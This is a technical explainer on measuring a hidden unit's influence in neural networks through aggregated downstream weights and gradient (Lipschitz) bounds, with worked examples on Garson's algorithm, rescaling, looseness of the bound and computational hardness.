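# How much a hidden unit influences a neural network's output, measured from downstream weights and gradient bounds

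## Hidden units, gradients and the meanings of influence

An artificial neural network computes an output from a list of numbers through many intermediate values, called hidden units or neurons. In a network that estimates house prices, for example, the inputs might be a district's location and the age of its buildings, and the output is a price. Training determines what the hidden units compute, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance. Anyone who wants to explain or shrink the network therefore needs a way to tell which units matter.

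A hidden unit can affect a neural network's output only through the connections that come after it. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) proposes a measure of the unit's influence that uses only the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The measure is calculated by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each route from the unit to the output, then adding up the products. The sum, called the unit's aggregated downstream weight or z, is a proven upper limit on how fast the output can change when the unit changes. It is harder to determine whether a unit with a large z also has a large influence, partly because "influence" has at least four meanings in this literature.

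### From inputs to output

A feedforward network passes values through layers of units in one direction. Each unit multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Tsang and colleagues worked mainly with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU(t) = max(0, t)). For example, a unit with weights 3 and −1 and bias −2 that receives the values 1 and 2 has a total of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and returns 0. If the first value rises from 1 to 2, the total becomes 2 and the unit returns 2.

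Their notation writes x for the list of inputs, which counts as layer 0, h(ℓ) for the list of values in hidden layer ℓ, and L for the number of hidden layers. The whole computation is then

h(0) = x

h(ℓ) = φ(W(ℓ) h(ℓ−1) + b(ℓ)), for ℓ = 1, …, L

y = w_y · h(L) + b_y

Here W(ℓ) is a matrix whose entry in row j and column i is the weight from unit i of layer ℓ−1 to unit j of layer ℓ. The vector b(ℓ) holds the biases, and φ applies the activation function to each entry. The output y is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, with weights w_y. Without φ, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and a unit's influence would be one fixed number. The bend in the ReLU lets a network fit curves and combine inputs, but it also makes influence hard to measure.

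### Paths, gradients and activation patterns

A path is a chain of connections from a unit to the output, through one unit in each later layer. Tsang and colleagues looked for interactions in networks with four hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units. A unit in the first layer has 100 × 60 × 20 = 120,000 paths to the output, and a change in the unit can travel along all of them at once.

The gradient of the output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes with a small change in that unit, at a given input and with the other units in its layer held fixed. If the gradient is 5, raising the unit by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.05. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) defines a unit's influence as this rate and writes it as a sum over paths from the unit to the output. A path contributes the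 product of its weights if every later ReLU unit on it is on, meaning that the unit's total input is positive, and contributes nothing otherwise.

Suppose a unit feeds two later units, A and B, with weights 2 and −3, and the output is 4A + B. The path through A contributes 2 × 4 = 8 to the gradient when A is on, and the path through B contributes −3 × 1 = −3 when B is on. With the same weights, the gradient is therefore 5 when both are on, 8 when only A is on, −3 when only B is on, and 0 when both are off.

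The activation pattern for a given input is the record of which ReLU units are on and which are off. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) writes it as a binary string with one digit for each hidden unit. A network of n ReLU units has at most 2^n patterns, and Balduzzi and Ghifary point out that for any one of them, the output is a linear function of the inputs. The inputs that share a pattern make up an activation region, and a unit's gradient is constant throughout the region. Many conceivable patterns may never arise. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists seven patterns, out of 64 conceivable ones, for a network with two inputs and six hidden units. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) describes the case in which a whole layer is off, so the output is constant and every earlier unit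 has a gradient of zero, whatever its weights.

The slope of a ReLU is undefined where its input is exactly zero. Software must assign a value there, and the PyTorch library uses 0. The expression 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch computes 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) use this example in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, then prove that almost every choice of weights and biases avoids the problem.

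The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number such that the output never changes by more than that number times the change in the unit or input. Unlike the gradient at one input, it gives a guarantee for all inputs. For y = 3x it is 3, and for the ReLU it is 1. For a smooth function with a single output, the constant equals the largest size of the gradient, a long-known result that Jordan and Dimakis extend to functions with corners and with several outputs. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) states that a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient found in any of its linear regions. In the example with A and B, the constant for the unit is 8 if some values switch A on while B is off, and smaller otherwise. A local Lipschitz constant covers only a chosen set of inputs and can be much lower than the global one.

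### Four quantities under one name

By a unit's influence, researchers may mean its gradient at one input, which describes the effect of a small change to the unit. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019), which concerns inputs rather than hidden units, argues that the gradient measures what a perturbation would do, but not which input influenced a particular output.

They may also mean the largest gradient over all inputs, which is the Lipschitz constant with respect to the unit. This worst case gives one number per unit instead of one per unit and input. The aggregated downstream weight is an upper limit on this constant. Tsang and colleagues justify using the weight to measure importance by arguing that gradients are common importance measures, so a limit on the gradient "approximates how important the variable can be". The words "can be" matter here, because the limit may be larger than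 the gradient at any actual input.

The removal effect is the change in the output, or in accuracy, when an experimenter replaces the unit's value with zero or another fixed value, an operation usually called ablation. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, treats ablation and attribution as separate families of methods for finding important neurons. The measured effect depends on the replacement value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, introduces ablation as replacement with a vector of zeros, but its experiments substitute values that the same component took on 15 other prompts.

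Finally, a unit's influence can mean its share of a prediction. Methods that measure this compare the network's output on the actual input with its output on a neutral reference input, the baseline, and divide the difference among the inputs or units. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call a method complete if the shares add up to that difference. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies each input's average by that input's change from the baseline. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) extend it to hidden units and call the result conductance.

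A unit's gradient and the effect of removing it can differ even with a single ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x could equally be the value h of a hidden unit that feeds one later ReLU. At h = 2, the later unit's input is −1, so it is off and the output is 1. A small change in h leaves it off, so the gradient is zero. Setting h to zero turns the later unit on and reduces the output from 1 to 0. The removal effect is therefore the whole output, even though the gradient is zero. Replacing h with 1.5 instead of 0 would leave the output unchanged. The gradient can also be larger than the removal effect. If the output is ReLU(h − 1) and h is 1.1, the gradient is 1, but removing the unit lowers the output by only 0.1.

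Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, relate removal to gradients. The effect of setting an input to zero equals its value times the average gradient between zero and that value, and the same holds for a hidden unit if the rest of its layer stays fixed. In the example with h = 2, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is one half and the removal effect is 2 times one half, or 1. Because an average cannot exceed a maximum, the size of a removal effect is at most the size of the unit's value times the unit's Lipschitz constant. The constant has to cover every combination of values that removal can produce, including combinations that no real input produces. This inequality makes gradient bounds relevant to removal experiments, but it also depends on the unit's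 value, which the weights after the unit do not determine.

Ignoring an input's value can reverse a ranking of influence. Ancona and colleagues imagine two investments whose total worth after ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar adds far more to the total if it goes into the second. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000, but its total of 115,000 is correct.) *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same distinction between sensitivity and attribution, using the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection. In that study, multiplying each input by its gradient gives two of the three variables little credit near the centre of the system's trajectory,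 where their values are close to zero.

Removal effects and shares also differ when two units interact. Suppose two hidden units, u₁ and u₂, have the values 1 and 3, and the later layers compute the smaller of the two, which a ReLU network can do as ReLU(u₁) − ReLU(u₁ − u₂). The output is 1. The four quantities are as follows, with zero as both the replacement value and the baseline.

| Quantity | Unit with value 1 | Unit with value 3 |
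|---|---|---|
| Gradient at this input | 1 | 0 |
| Largest gradient over all values | 1 | 1 |
| Removal effect | 1 | 1 |
| Share by integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |

The removal effects add up to 2 although the output is only 1, because removing either unit reduces the output to zero. The shares add up to 1, as they must, but another complete method, the Shapley value from game theory, would give each unit one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss the function with inputs in place of hidden units, concede that the choice between the two divisions is somewhat subjective. Anyone who claims that z tracks influence therefore needs to say which kind of influence they mean. The claim is strongest for the largest gradient, where there is a proof, and needs to be tested empirically for the other three.

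### What the weights can and cannot provide

A measure built from weights alone is useful mostly for practical reasons. It needs no data, so it works when the training set is private or lost, and the choice of test inputs can't bias the result. It also takes little compute, because one backward pass over the weight matrices, from the output towards the inputs, yields z for every unit in every layer. In the network with layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units, that pass takes 1,200 + 6,000 + 14,000 = 21,200 multiplications, roughly the work of running the network once on one example. A removal experiment needs a separate run for each unit on each input. With 320 hidden units and 10,000 examples, that comes to 3.2 million runs, not counting any that remove two units together. Ordinary gradients need an intermediate amount of compute, since Ancona and colleagues count one forward and one backward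 pass per input, however many features it has.

However, the weights carry no information about which inputs occur. Suppose a unit's only path to the output runs through a later unit that computes ReLU(h − 100), with an outgoing weight of 50. If h never rises above 10 on real data, the later unit never turns on, and an engineer could delete both units without changing the output. The product of the weights along the path is still 50. The bias of −100 hints at the problem, but z leaves out the biases. The earlier example with A and B has a milder form of this problem. Its gradient is always 5 if real inputs always switch on both A and B, and never more than 3 in size if they never switch on A, but the downstream weights are the same in both cases.

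Computing gradients at real inputs reduces this difficulty but does not remove it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two models that agree on every input the data can contain but have different slopes with respect to one variable. That variable has no direct effect in the data, and its correct score is zero in both models. All four gradient-based methods compared, including integrated gradients, gave it a nonzero score in the model with the nonzero slope. These methods at least start from inputs that occur, whereas a product of weights uses no inputs and can only bound the effect a unit could have under some activation pattern, which may never arise.

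The evidence on z begins with the proof of the bound and the difficulty of computing anything tighter. These results are certain but concern only the worst case. Simulated data come next because the right answer is known in advance, followed by removal experiments on trained networks, which test influence directly. Large language models come last because their layers depart from the formulas above and most of the evidence on them is observational.

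## The aggregated downstream weight and the proof that it bounds the gradient

In his 1991 article *Interpreting neural-network connection weights*, G. David Garson proposed multiplying absolute weights along paths to rank the inputs of a small network. A. T. C. Goh described the calculation in more detail in 1995. Tsang and colleagues drew on both for the aggregated downstream weight. They applied the calculation to hidden units instead of inputs, in networks of any depth, and proved that the result bounds the gradient of the network's output with respect to the unit.

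### Garson's algorithm

Garson's algorithm applies to a network with one hidden layer and one output. Write w_ji for the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j for the weight from that unit to the output. The path from input i through unit j then has the absolute product |w_ji v_j|. The algorithm divides this product by the total for all inputs at the same hidden unit, and adds up the resulting shares over the hidden units. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), which predicts radon levels in an underground laboratory, gives the formula in this form:

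G_i = Σ_j ( |w_ji v_j| / Σ_k |w_jk v_j| )

Many versions then divide each G_i by the sum of them all, so that the scores add up to 1.

A small network can illustrate this calculation and everything that follows. Three units, A, B and C, feed two ReLU units, P and Q, and the output is the difference between P and Q:

P = ReLU(2A + B + 0.5C)

Q = ReLU(2A − B)

y = P − Q

In Garson's method, A, B and C are the inputs. Their absolute products are 2, 1 and 0.5 at P, and 2, 1 and 0 at Q. The shares are therefore 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 at P, and 2/3, 1/3 and 0 at Q. Adding each input's shares and dividing by the total gives A 62% of the importance, B 31% and C 7%.

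The outgoing weight v_j appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so the division cancels it. Changing Q's outgoing weight from −1 to −0.01 almost disconnects Q from the output, yet the scores stay at 62%, 31% and 7%. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019) point out this problem in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*. They had trained a network with six hidden units to predict how fast a pair of enzymes decolourises a dye, and they adopted a modified version that multiplies each share by |v_j| after the division. With Q almost disconnected, the modified version raises C's score from 7% to 14%, because C acts only through P.

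Publications attribute different formulas to Garson. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* gives the formula without v_j. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, code from an R package, computes the full products and then divides them, so v_j cancels there as well. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* prints the modified formula under the name "Garson equation". *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* prints another variant, which keeps v_j after the division but omits its absolute value bars, so the denominator reduces to the signed sum of the outgoing weights. In the example that sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so the scores are undefined. Comparing "Garson importances" from two papers therefore requires checking which formula each one used.

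### From inputs to hidden units

Tsang and colleagues drop the division and keep the raw products. For the units of layer ℓ they define

z(ℓ) = |w_y|ᵀ |W(L)| |W(L−1)| … |W(ℓ+1)|

The bars turn every entry of a matrix into its absolute value before any multiplication takes place, and the symbol ᵀ lays the list of output weights out as a row. The result is a list with one number for each unit in the layer. For the last hidden layer no matrices remain, and z is simply the absolute value of the unit's output weight. Each earlier layer follows from the one after it:

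z_i(ℓ) = Σ_j z_j(ℓ+1) |W_ji(ℓ+1)|

In the example, P and Q have output weights 1 and −1, so z is 1 for both. One layer back, z is 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 for A, 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 for B, and 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.5 for C. Multiplying the matrices of absolute weights equals taking the product of the absolute weights along each path to the output and adding these products. The same holds with more layers.

The aggregated weight keeps the raw products because a percentage cannot bound a rate of change. If Q's outgoing weight were −100 instead of −1, the output could change much faster as A changes. The aggregated weight of A would rise from 4 to 202, but Garson's score would stay at 62%.

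Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, had already adapted Garson's algorithm to hidden units in a different way. For each input, they calculate the share of its path products that runs through each hidden unit, then add up these shares over the inputs. In the example, A and B each split their products equally between P and Q, and C sends everything through P, so P gets two thirds of the total and Q gets one third. By contrast, z is 1 for both. The two measures differ because theirs includes the weights that lead into a unit, while z depends only on what comes after it.

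Kingston and colleagues used the score for pruning. They retrained the network many times on randomly shuffled targets and deleted any hidden unit whose score did not exceed the 95th percentile of its scores in the retrained networks. This procedure tests whether a unit's score could have arisen by chance, but it does not bound how much the unit can affect the output.

### The lemma and its proof

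A function is K-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most K. Lemma 3 in the paper by Tsang and colleagues guarantees that if the activation function is 1-Lipschitz, the output y is z_i(ℓ)-Lipschitz with respect to the unit h_i(ℓ). This means that changing the unit by δ, while the other units in its layer keep their values, changes the output by at most z_i(ℓ)|δ|. The condition holds for ReLU, whose slope is 0 or 1, and for tanh, whose slope never exceeds 1.

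Tsang and colleagues write that their definition "computes Lipschitz constants", which is true only in the loose sense that z is a valid K, though not necessarily the smallest one. The same caution applies to Liu (2018), who calls z an approximation of hidden unit influence in the slides *Neural Interaction Detector*.

The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so for the proof Tsang and colleagues replace it with a sequence of smooth 1-Lipschitz functions that converge to it. One suitable sequence is ln(1 + e^(kt))/k for increasingly large k. Each function has a slope between 0 and 1 and stays within about 0.69/k of ReLU(t). Because z depends only on the weights, it is the same for every k, and an inequality that holds for every k also holds in the limit.

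**Chain rule.** Unit j of the next layer adds up its weighted inputs and its bias to a total, s_j, and returns φ(s_j). Let d_j stand for the slope of φ at s_j. A small change in h_i moves s_j at the rate W_ji, and the activation function multiplies that rate by d_j:

∂h_j(ℓ+1)/∂h_i(ℓ) = d_j W_ji(ℓ+1)

The biases drop out of this formula because they are constants. They still matter indirectly, since they help determine s_j and therefore the slope.

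**Expansion into paths.** The chain rule multiplies these rates from layer to layer and adds up the results over all units on the way. Suppose a path from unit i to the output has the weights a₁, a₂, …, a_m, and that the units it passes through have the slopes d₁, …, d_(m−1). Then

∂y/∂h_i = Σ over paths of (a₁ a₂ ⋯ a_m)(d₁ d₂ ⋯ d_(m−1))

For a ReLU network, this is Balduzzi and Ghifary's sum over active paths. In the example, A has two paths, and its gradient is 2d_P − 2d_Q.

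Every slope has an absolute value of at most 1, and so does any product of slopes. A path's contribution is therefore at most |a₁ a₂ ⋯ a_m| in absolute value. For A, neither path can contribute more than 2.

**Triangle inequality.** The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms. This gives

|∂y/∂h_i| ≤ Σ over paths of |a₁| |a₂| ⋯ |a_m| = z_i(ℓ)

For A, the inequality is |2d_P − 2d_Q| ≤ 2 + 2 = 4.

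The bound holds for every value of the unit and of all the other units, so it also holds for the largest gradient. For a smooth function, the largest gradient is the Lipschitz constant, which proves the lemma.

A direct argument gives the same bound without using slopes. If unit i changes by δ, the total input to unit j in the next layer changes by W_ji δ. Since φ is 1-Lipschitz, the value of unit j changes by at most |W_ji||δ|. In the layer after that, the value of unit k changes by at most Σ_j |W_kj||W_ji||δ|. Repeating this step up to the output gives the bound z_i|δ|. This argument doesn't require smoothing the ReLU. It also covers changing several units in a layer at once, in which case the bound is the sum of their individual bounds.

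### When the bound is exact

Replacing the slopes with 1 and the path products with their absolute values both discard information. In a ReLU network, the gradient reaches z at some input only if every path with a non-zero product is on at that input and all these products have the same sign. Unit B meets both conditions at A = B = C = 1. P and Q are both on, and the paths through them have products 1 × 1 = 1 and −1 × −1 = 1, so the gradient is 2, equal to z. Unit C has a single path, so its bound of 0.5 is exact whenever P is on.

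Unit A never reaches its bound of 4. Its path products are 2 and −2, so its gradient is 0 when both P and Q are on and 2 when only P is on. For non-negative A, B and C, these are the only possibilities except when all three are zero. A's largest gradient is therefore 2, the same as B's, although A's z is twice as large.

Critics of weight-based scores object to both simplifications. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that such scores are unlikely to work well in deeper networks, because a unit's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance when the unit is inactive. Kingston and colleagues object to the absolute values because Garson's algorithm adds together effects that should partly cancel, as when an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another. Unit A has opposing effects of this kind. Both objections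 weaken the case for using z to rank units, but neither affects the lemma, since a path that is off or that cancels another only moves the gradient further below the limit.

An obvious way to account for cancellation is to use the signed path sum, which follows the same recursion as z without the absolute value bars. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls this the connection weights method, attributes it to Olden and colleagues (2004), and notes that it ignores all biases and activation functions. According to NeuralNetTools' *olden*, the method consistently beat Garson's algorithm on simulated data. In the example, the signed sums are 0 for A, 2 for B and 0.5 for C. They equal the gradient at any input where all the paths are on, such as A = B = C = 1.

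However, the signed sum does not bound the gradient. A's signed sum is 0, but when B exceeds 2A, unit Q turns off, the cancellation stops, and the output's gradient with respect to A is 2. Deleting A because its signed sum is 0 could therefore change the output considerably.

*Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance* (Niño-Adan, Portillo et al., 2021) extends Garson's formula to several layers by multiplying the signed matrices and taking the absolute value at the end. In the example, this gives A 0%, B 80% and C 20%, whereas taking the absolute values first gives 62%, 31% and 7%. Taking them last suits the paper's experiments, which used the identity activation φ(t) = t, because the network is then linear and the signed product is its exact slope. In a ReLU network, the same formula can give a score of zero to a unit that affects the output.

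Combining z with the signed path sum gives a tighter bound than z alone. The slopes of a ReLU are never negative, so the gradient lies between the sum of the negative path products and the sum of the positive ones. The larger of these two sums, in absolute value, is (z + |signed path sum|)/2. For A this is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, which happens to be the true maximum. The tighter bound requires one more pass over the weights, and it still counts paths that never turn on.

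| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated downstream weight, z | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Signed path sum | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Largest gradient for non-negative A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient at A = B = C = 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Removal effect at A = B = C = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

### Carrying the product down to the inputs

The proof does not require h_i to be a hidden unit. If the multiplication continues through the first weight matrix, the result, z(0), bounds the gradient of the output with respect to each input. This bound is Garson's sum of products without the division, extended to any number of layers.

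To see this in the example, let A, B and C be hidden units that depend on two inputs:

A = ReLU(x₁)

B = ReLU(x₂)

C = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The input x₁ reaches A and C with weight 1 each, so its bound is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. The bound for x₂, which reaches B and C, is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, all three hidden units have the value 1, and the actual gradients are 0.5 and 2.5. The bound is exact for x₂, but for x₁ it is nine times the actual gradient, and A accounts for 4 of the 4.5.

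For inputs, the number also depends on how the data were scaled. Niño-Adan and colleagues stress that standard practice is to divide each feature by a measure of its spread before training, so the network's weights refer to the divided values. They propose dividing each feature's score by the same measure to recover its contribution in the original units. The bound needs the same correction: if x₁ were a temperature divided by 10, the output could change by at most 0.45 per degree.

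### What the lemma implies for removal

As long as the rest of the layer keeps its values, a removal effect is at most |h_i| times the unit's Lipschitz constant. Since the lemma limits that constant to z_i,

|change in y| ≤ z_i |h_i|

If the experimenter substitutes another value, c, the limit becomes z_i|h_i − c|. Unlike z, both limits require data, or at least some knowledge of how large the unit's values get.

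At A = B = C = 1, P is 3.5, Q is 1 and the output is 2.5. Setting A to zero reduces P to 1.5 and turns Q off, so the output falls by 1. Setting B to zero reduces P to 2.5 and raises Q to 2, so the output falls by 2. Setting C to zero lowers the output by 0.5. The limits for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 0.5. All three hold, but A has the largest z even though removing B changes the output most.

Removing A changes the output even though A's gradient at this input is 0, because Q turns off once A falls below 0.5 and the gradient is 2 from there down to zero. The lemma covers this case because its bound holds at every value of A down to zero.

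The inequality supports conclusions in one direction only. If z_i|h_i| stays below 0.01 on every example in a data set, an engineer can delete the unit and know that no output on those examples will change by more than 0.01. A large value does not show that the unit matters. This makes the bound better suited to finding units that are safe to delete than to finding important ones. (NISP, a pruning method, also passes importance scores backwards through absolute weights.)

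When several units are removed from one layer together, the limit on the change in output is the sum of their separate limits. Removing A and B together lowers the output from 2.5 to 0.5, a change of 2, which is within the limit of 4 + 2 = 6. The effects of removing each unit separately add up to 3 rather than 2, so the two units interact. This interaction can't be detected from the limit, which is the same whether or not the units interact.

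### The rescaling problem

Two ReLU networks can compute the same function and have different values of z. The reason is that multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Suppose someone raises the weight from x₁ to A from 1 to 10, and divides A's outgoing weights by 10. The new unit, A′ = ReLU(10x₁), always equals 10A, and the later units become

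P = ReLU(0.2A′ + B + 0.5C)

Q = ReLU(0.2A′ − B)

Their values are the same as before for every input, and so is y. But the unit's aggregated weight is now 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 instead of 4, so it drops from first place to last, behind C. Since the multiplier is arbitrary, rescaling can put all the units in a layer that have non-zero z in any order.

The lemma holds in both networks. The gradient changes in the same way, with its largest value dropping from 2 to 0.2, because a change of 1 in A′ has the same effect on the output as a change of 0.1 in A. A hidden unit's gradient depends on the unit's scale, so comparing gradients across units is a problem when their scales have no common meaning. This limits the argument by Tsang and colleagues that z indicates importance because it bounds the gradient.

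Rescaling a unit does not change quantities that combine its incoming and outgoing sides. The limit on removal is 4 × 1 before the change and 0.4 × 10 after it, and the removal effect is 1 in both cases. The product of z and an incoming weight also stays at 4. Rescaling a later unit such as P does not change the z of A, because every path through P contains one weight that grows and one that shrinks by the same factor. For the same reason, the bounds for the inputs stay at 4.5 and 2.5.

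Tsang and colleagues never rank hidden units by z alone. They want to know which inputs interact, and they score a set of inputs I at first-layer unit i by

ω_i(I) = z_i(1) × min |W_ij(1)|, over the inputs j in I

They point out that this score is "agnostic to scaling ambiguity" in ReLU networks. In the example, C receives x₁ and x₂ with weights of 1, so the pair scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 at C, however C is scaled. A and B receive only one input each and contribute nothing. The inputs also meet later, at P and Q, but the method counts only interactions that arise in the first hidden layer, which keeps the search fast. Good results with this score therefore do not show that z by itself ranks units well.

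Training can make the scale less arbitrary. Tsang and colleagues trained their networks with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights, times a small constant, to the quantity that training minimises. Let a be the sum of a unit's absolute incoming weights and b the sum of its absolute outgoing weights. Rescaling by a factor c changes their contribution to the penalty from a + b to ca + b/c, which is smallest when the two terms are equal. For A, a is 1 and b is 4, so the minimum is at c = 2, where z becomes 2. With an L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, the minimum would be at c ≈ 1.7, with z about 2.4. Either penalty makes the numbers reproducible, but the scale still depends on the choice of penalty and not on the unit's influence. Some bounds are unchanged by any rescaling, but they take more work to compute.

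### Other activations, several outputs and skip connections

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as the GELU, which multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The GELU's slope reaches about 1.13 near t = 1.4, so it is not 1-Lipschitz and the lemma does not apply as stated. If P and Q were GELU units, the gradient of C could reach 0.5 × 1.13 ≈ 0.56, above its z of 0.5.

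If the absolute slope of the activation function never exceeds K, the bound can be corrected by multiplying by K for each later layer, which gives K^(L−ℓ) z_i(ℓ) for a unit in layer ℓ. For the first of four GELU layers, the factor is 1.13³, or about 1.4. With 30 later layers, it would be about 38. The factor is the same for all units in a layer, so it does not change their order, but it does affect comparisons between layers. For the sigmoid function, common in older networks, K is one quarter, so the factor shrinks as the number of later layers grows. GELU and sigmoid units cannot be rescaled freely as ReLU units can, because multiplying their input by 10 does not multiply their output by 10.

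A network with several outputs has a row of output weights for each one, so every hidden unit has a separate z for each output. The largest of these limits the change in any single output, and their sum limits the total absolute change. A classifier usually picks the class with the highest output, so the difference between two outputs matters more than either output alone, and it is best to start from the difference between their two rows of weights. Suppose the example has a second output, y₂ = P + Q. The difference y₂ − y is 2Q, which C cannot affect, and starting from the row (0, 2) correctly gives C a bound of 0. Adding C's bounds for the separate outputs would give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The NeuralNetTools code for Garson's algorithm stops with an error if a network has more than one output.

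Skip connections carry a unit's value past one or more layers, and the matrix product leaves out the paths they create. If A also fed the output directly with a weight of 3, the output would be y = P − Q + 3A. With Q off, the gradient with respect to A would be 2 + 3 = 5, which exceeds the product's bound of 4. Adding the new path's weight to the product gives the correct bound, 7. NeuralNetTools doesn't support Garson's algorithm for networks with skip connections and refers users to Olden's method.

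In a residual network, each block adds its result to its own input, so the correction has the same form for every block. A block that computes h + V φ(W h) contributes the factor I + |V||W| to the product, where the identity matrix I represents the direct route around the block. Every unit therefore has at least one path that no activation function within the block can switch off.

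## How loose the bound is and what a tighter one costs

The aggregated downstream weight z can exceed a unit's largest gradient because it is computed without cancellation between paths and with every later unit on. Tighter bounds take more computation, and computing the largest gradient exactly is infeasible for large networks.

### How the gap grows with width and depth

Suppose a unit h feeds n later units, each with weight 1 and the same bias, and the output weights of these units alternate between 1 and −1. If n is even, the later units' contributions cancel and h has no effect on the output. But z equals n, so doubling the width doubles z.

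Depth can make the gap grow exponentially. Take a chain of layers with two units each:

P₁ = ReLU(2h), Q₁ = ReLU(h)

P₂ = ReLU(2P₁ − 2Q₁), Q₂ = ReLU(P₁ − Q₁)

Later layers repeat the second line, and the output is the difference between the last P and the last Q. For non-negative h, P₁ − Q₁ equals h and every later layer preserves this difference, so the output is h and the Lipschitz constant is 1. Each layer multiplies z by 3, so z is 9 after two layers and 59,049 after ten. Tracking the positive and negative paths separately only roughly halves this, to 29,525.

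Random weights give a better idea of an ordinary network. Suppose m hidden layers of n units follow the unit, and all weights have the same size but independent random signs. There are n^m paths, and z adds them all up. A sum of N terms with random signs typically has a size of about √N rather than N. If each later unit is also off half the time, independently of the signs, only one path in 2^m is on. The typical gradient is then smaller than z by a factor of (2n)^(m/2):

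| Units per layer | One later layer | Two later layers | Three later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 50 | 354 |
| 100 | 14 | 200 | 2,828 |
| 400 | 28 | 800 | 22,627 |

Cancellation loosens the bound by a factor of √n per layer and inactive units by only √2, so cancellation matters far more in wide networks of this kind.

These factors compare z with a typical gradient, but z is a limit on the largest one. With a single later layer, the worst activation pattern turns on only the paths of one sign, which gives a gradient of about half of z. With two later layers, the largest gradient is a smaller fraction of z, because each unit lies on many paths and no pattern can turn on all the positive paths without some negative ones. For two layers of 100 units with weights of size 1 and random sign, z is 10,000. The largest gradient over all 2^200 patterns averages at most about 1,670, by a standard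 inequality for the maximum of many random sums, so z overstates the worst case by a factor of roughly six or more.

Another bound that takes little compute is tighter here. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and the product of these values across layers also limits the gradient. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) extends this product to any function that software can differentiate automatically, under the name AutoLip. For a single unit, the first factor is the Euclidean length of its vector of outgoing weights. In the random example the product is about 10 × 20 × 10 = 2,000, a fifth of z, because a singular value depends on the signs of the matrix's entries. An engineer can compute both bounds and keep the smaller. Rescaling a later unit can change the product of singular values, though it doesn't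 change z.

The product is also loose. It is exact only if each activation layer maps the direction that one matrix stretches most onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux prove that if these directions are random and the layers are wide, even the best choice of active units passes on only about 1/π of the stretch. For a network with five weight matrices, each dominated by one direction, the product is then too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. They present this as the largest improvement to hope for, since the directions in a trained network are not independent.

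### Why nobody can compute the exact value in general

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks because they count weight matrices. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems, for which decades of research have found none. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In their proof, choosing which units are on amounts to setting on/off variables to maximise a quadratic function, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

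An approximation would be enough for most purposes, but Jordan and Dimakis show that a guaranteed one is also hard to compute. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time in the worst case. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. The theorem applies when a change in the inputs is measured by the largest change to any one input or by the sum of the absolute changes.

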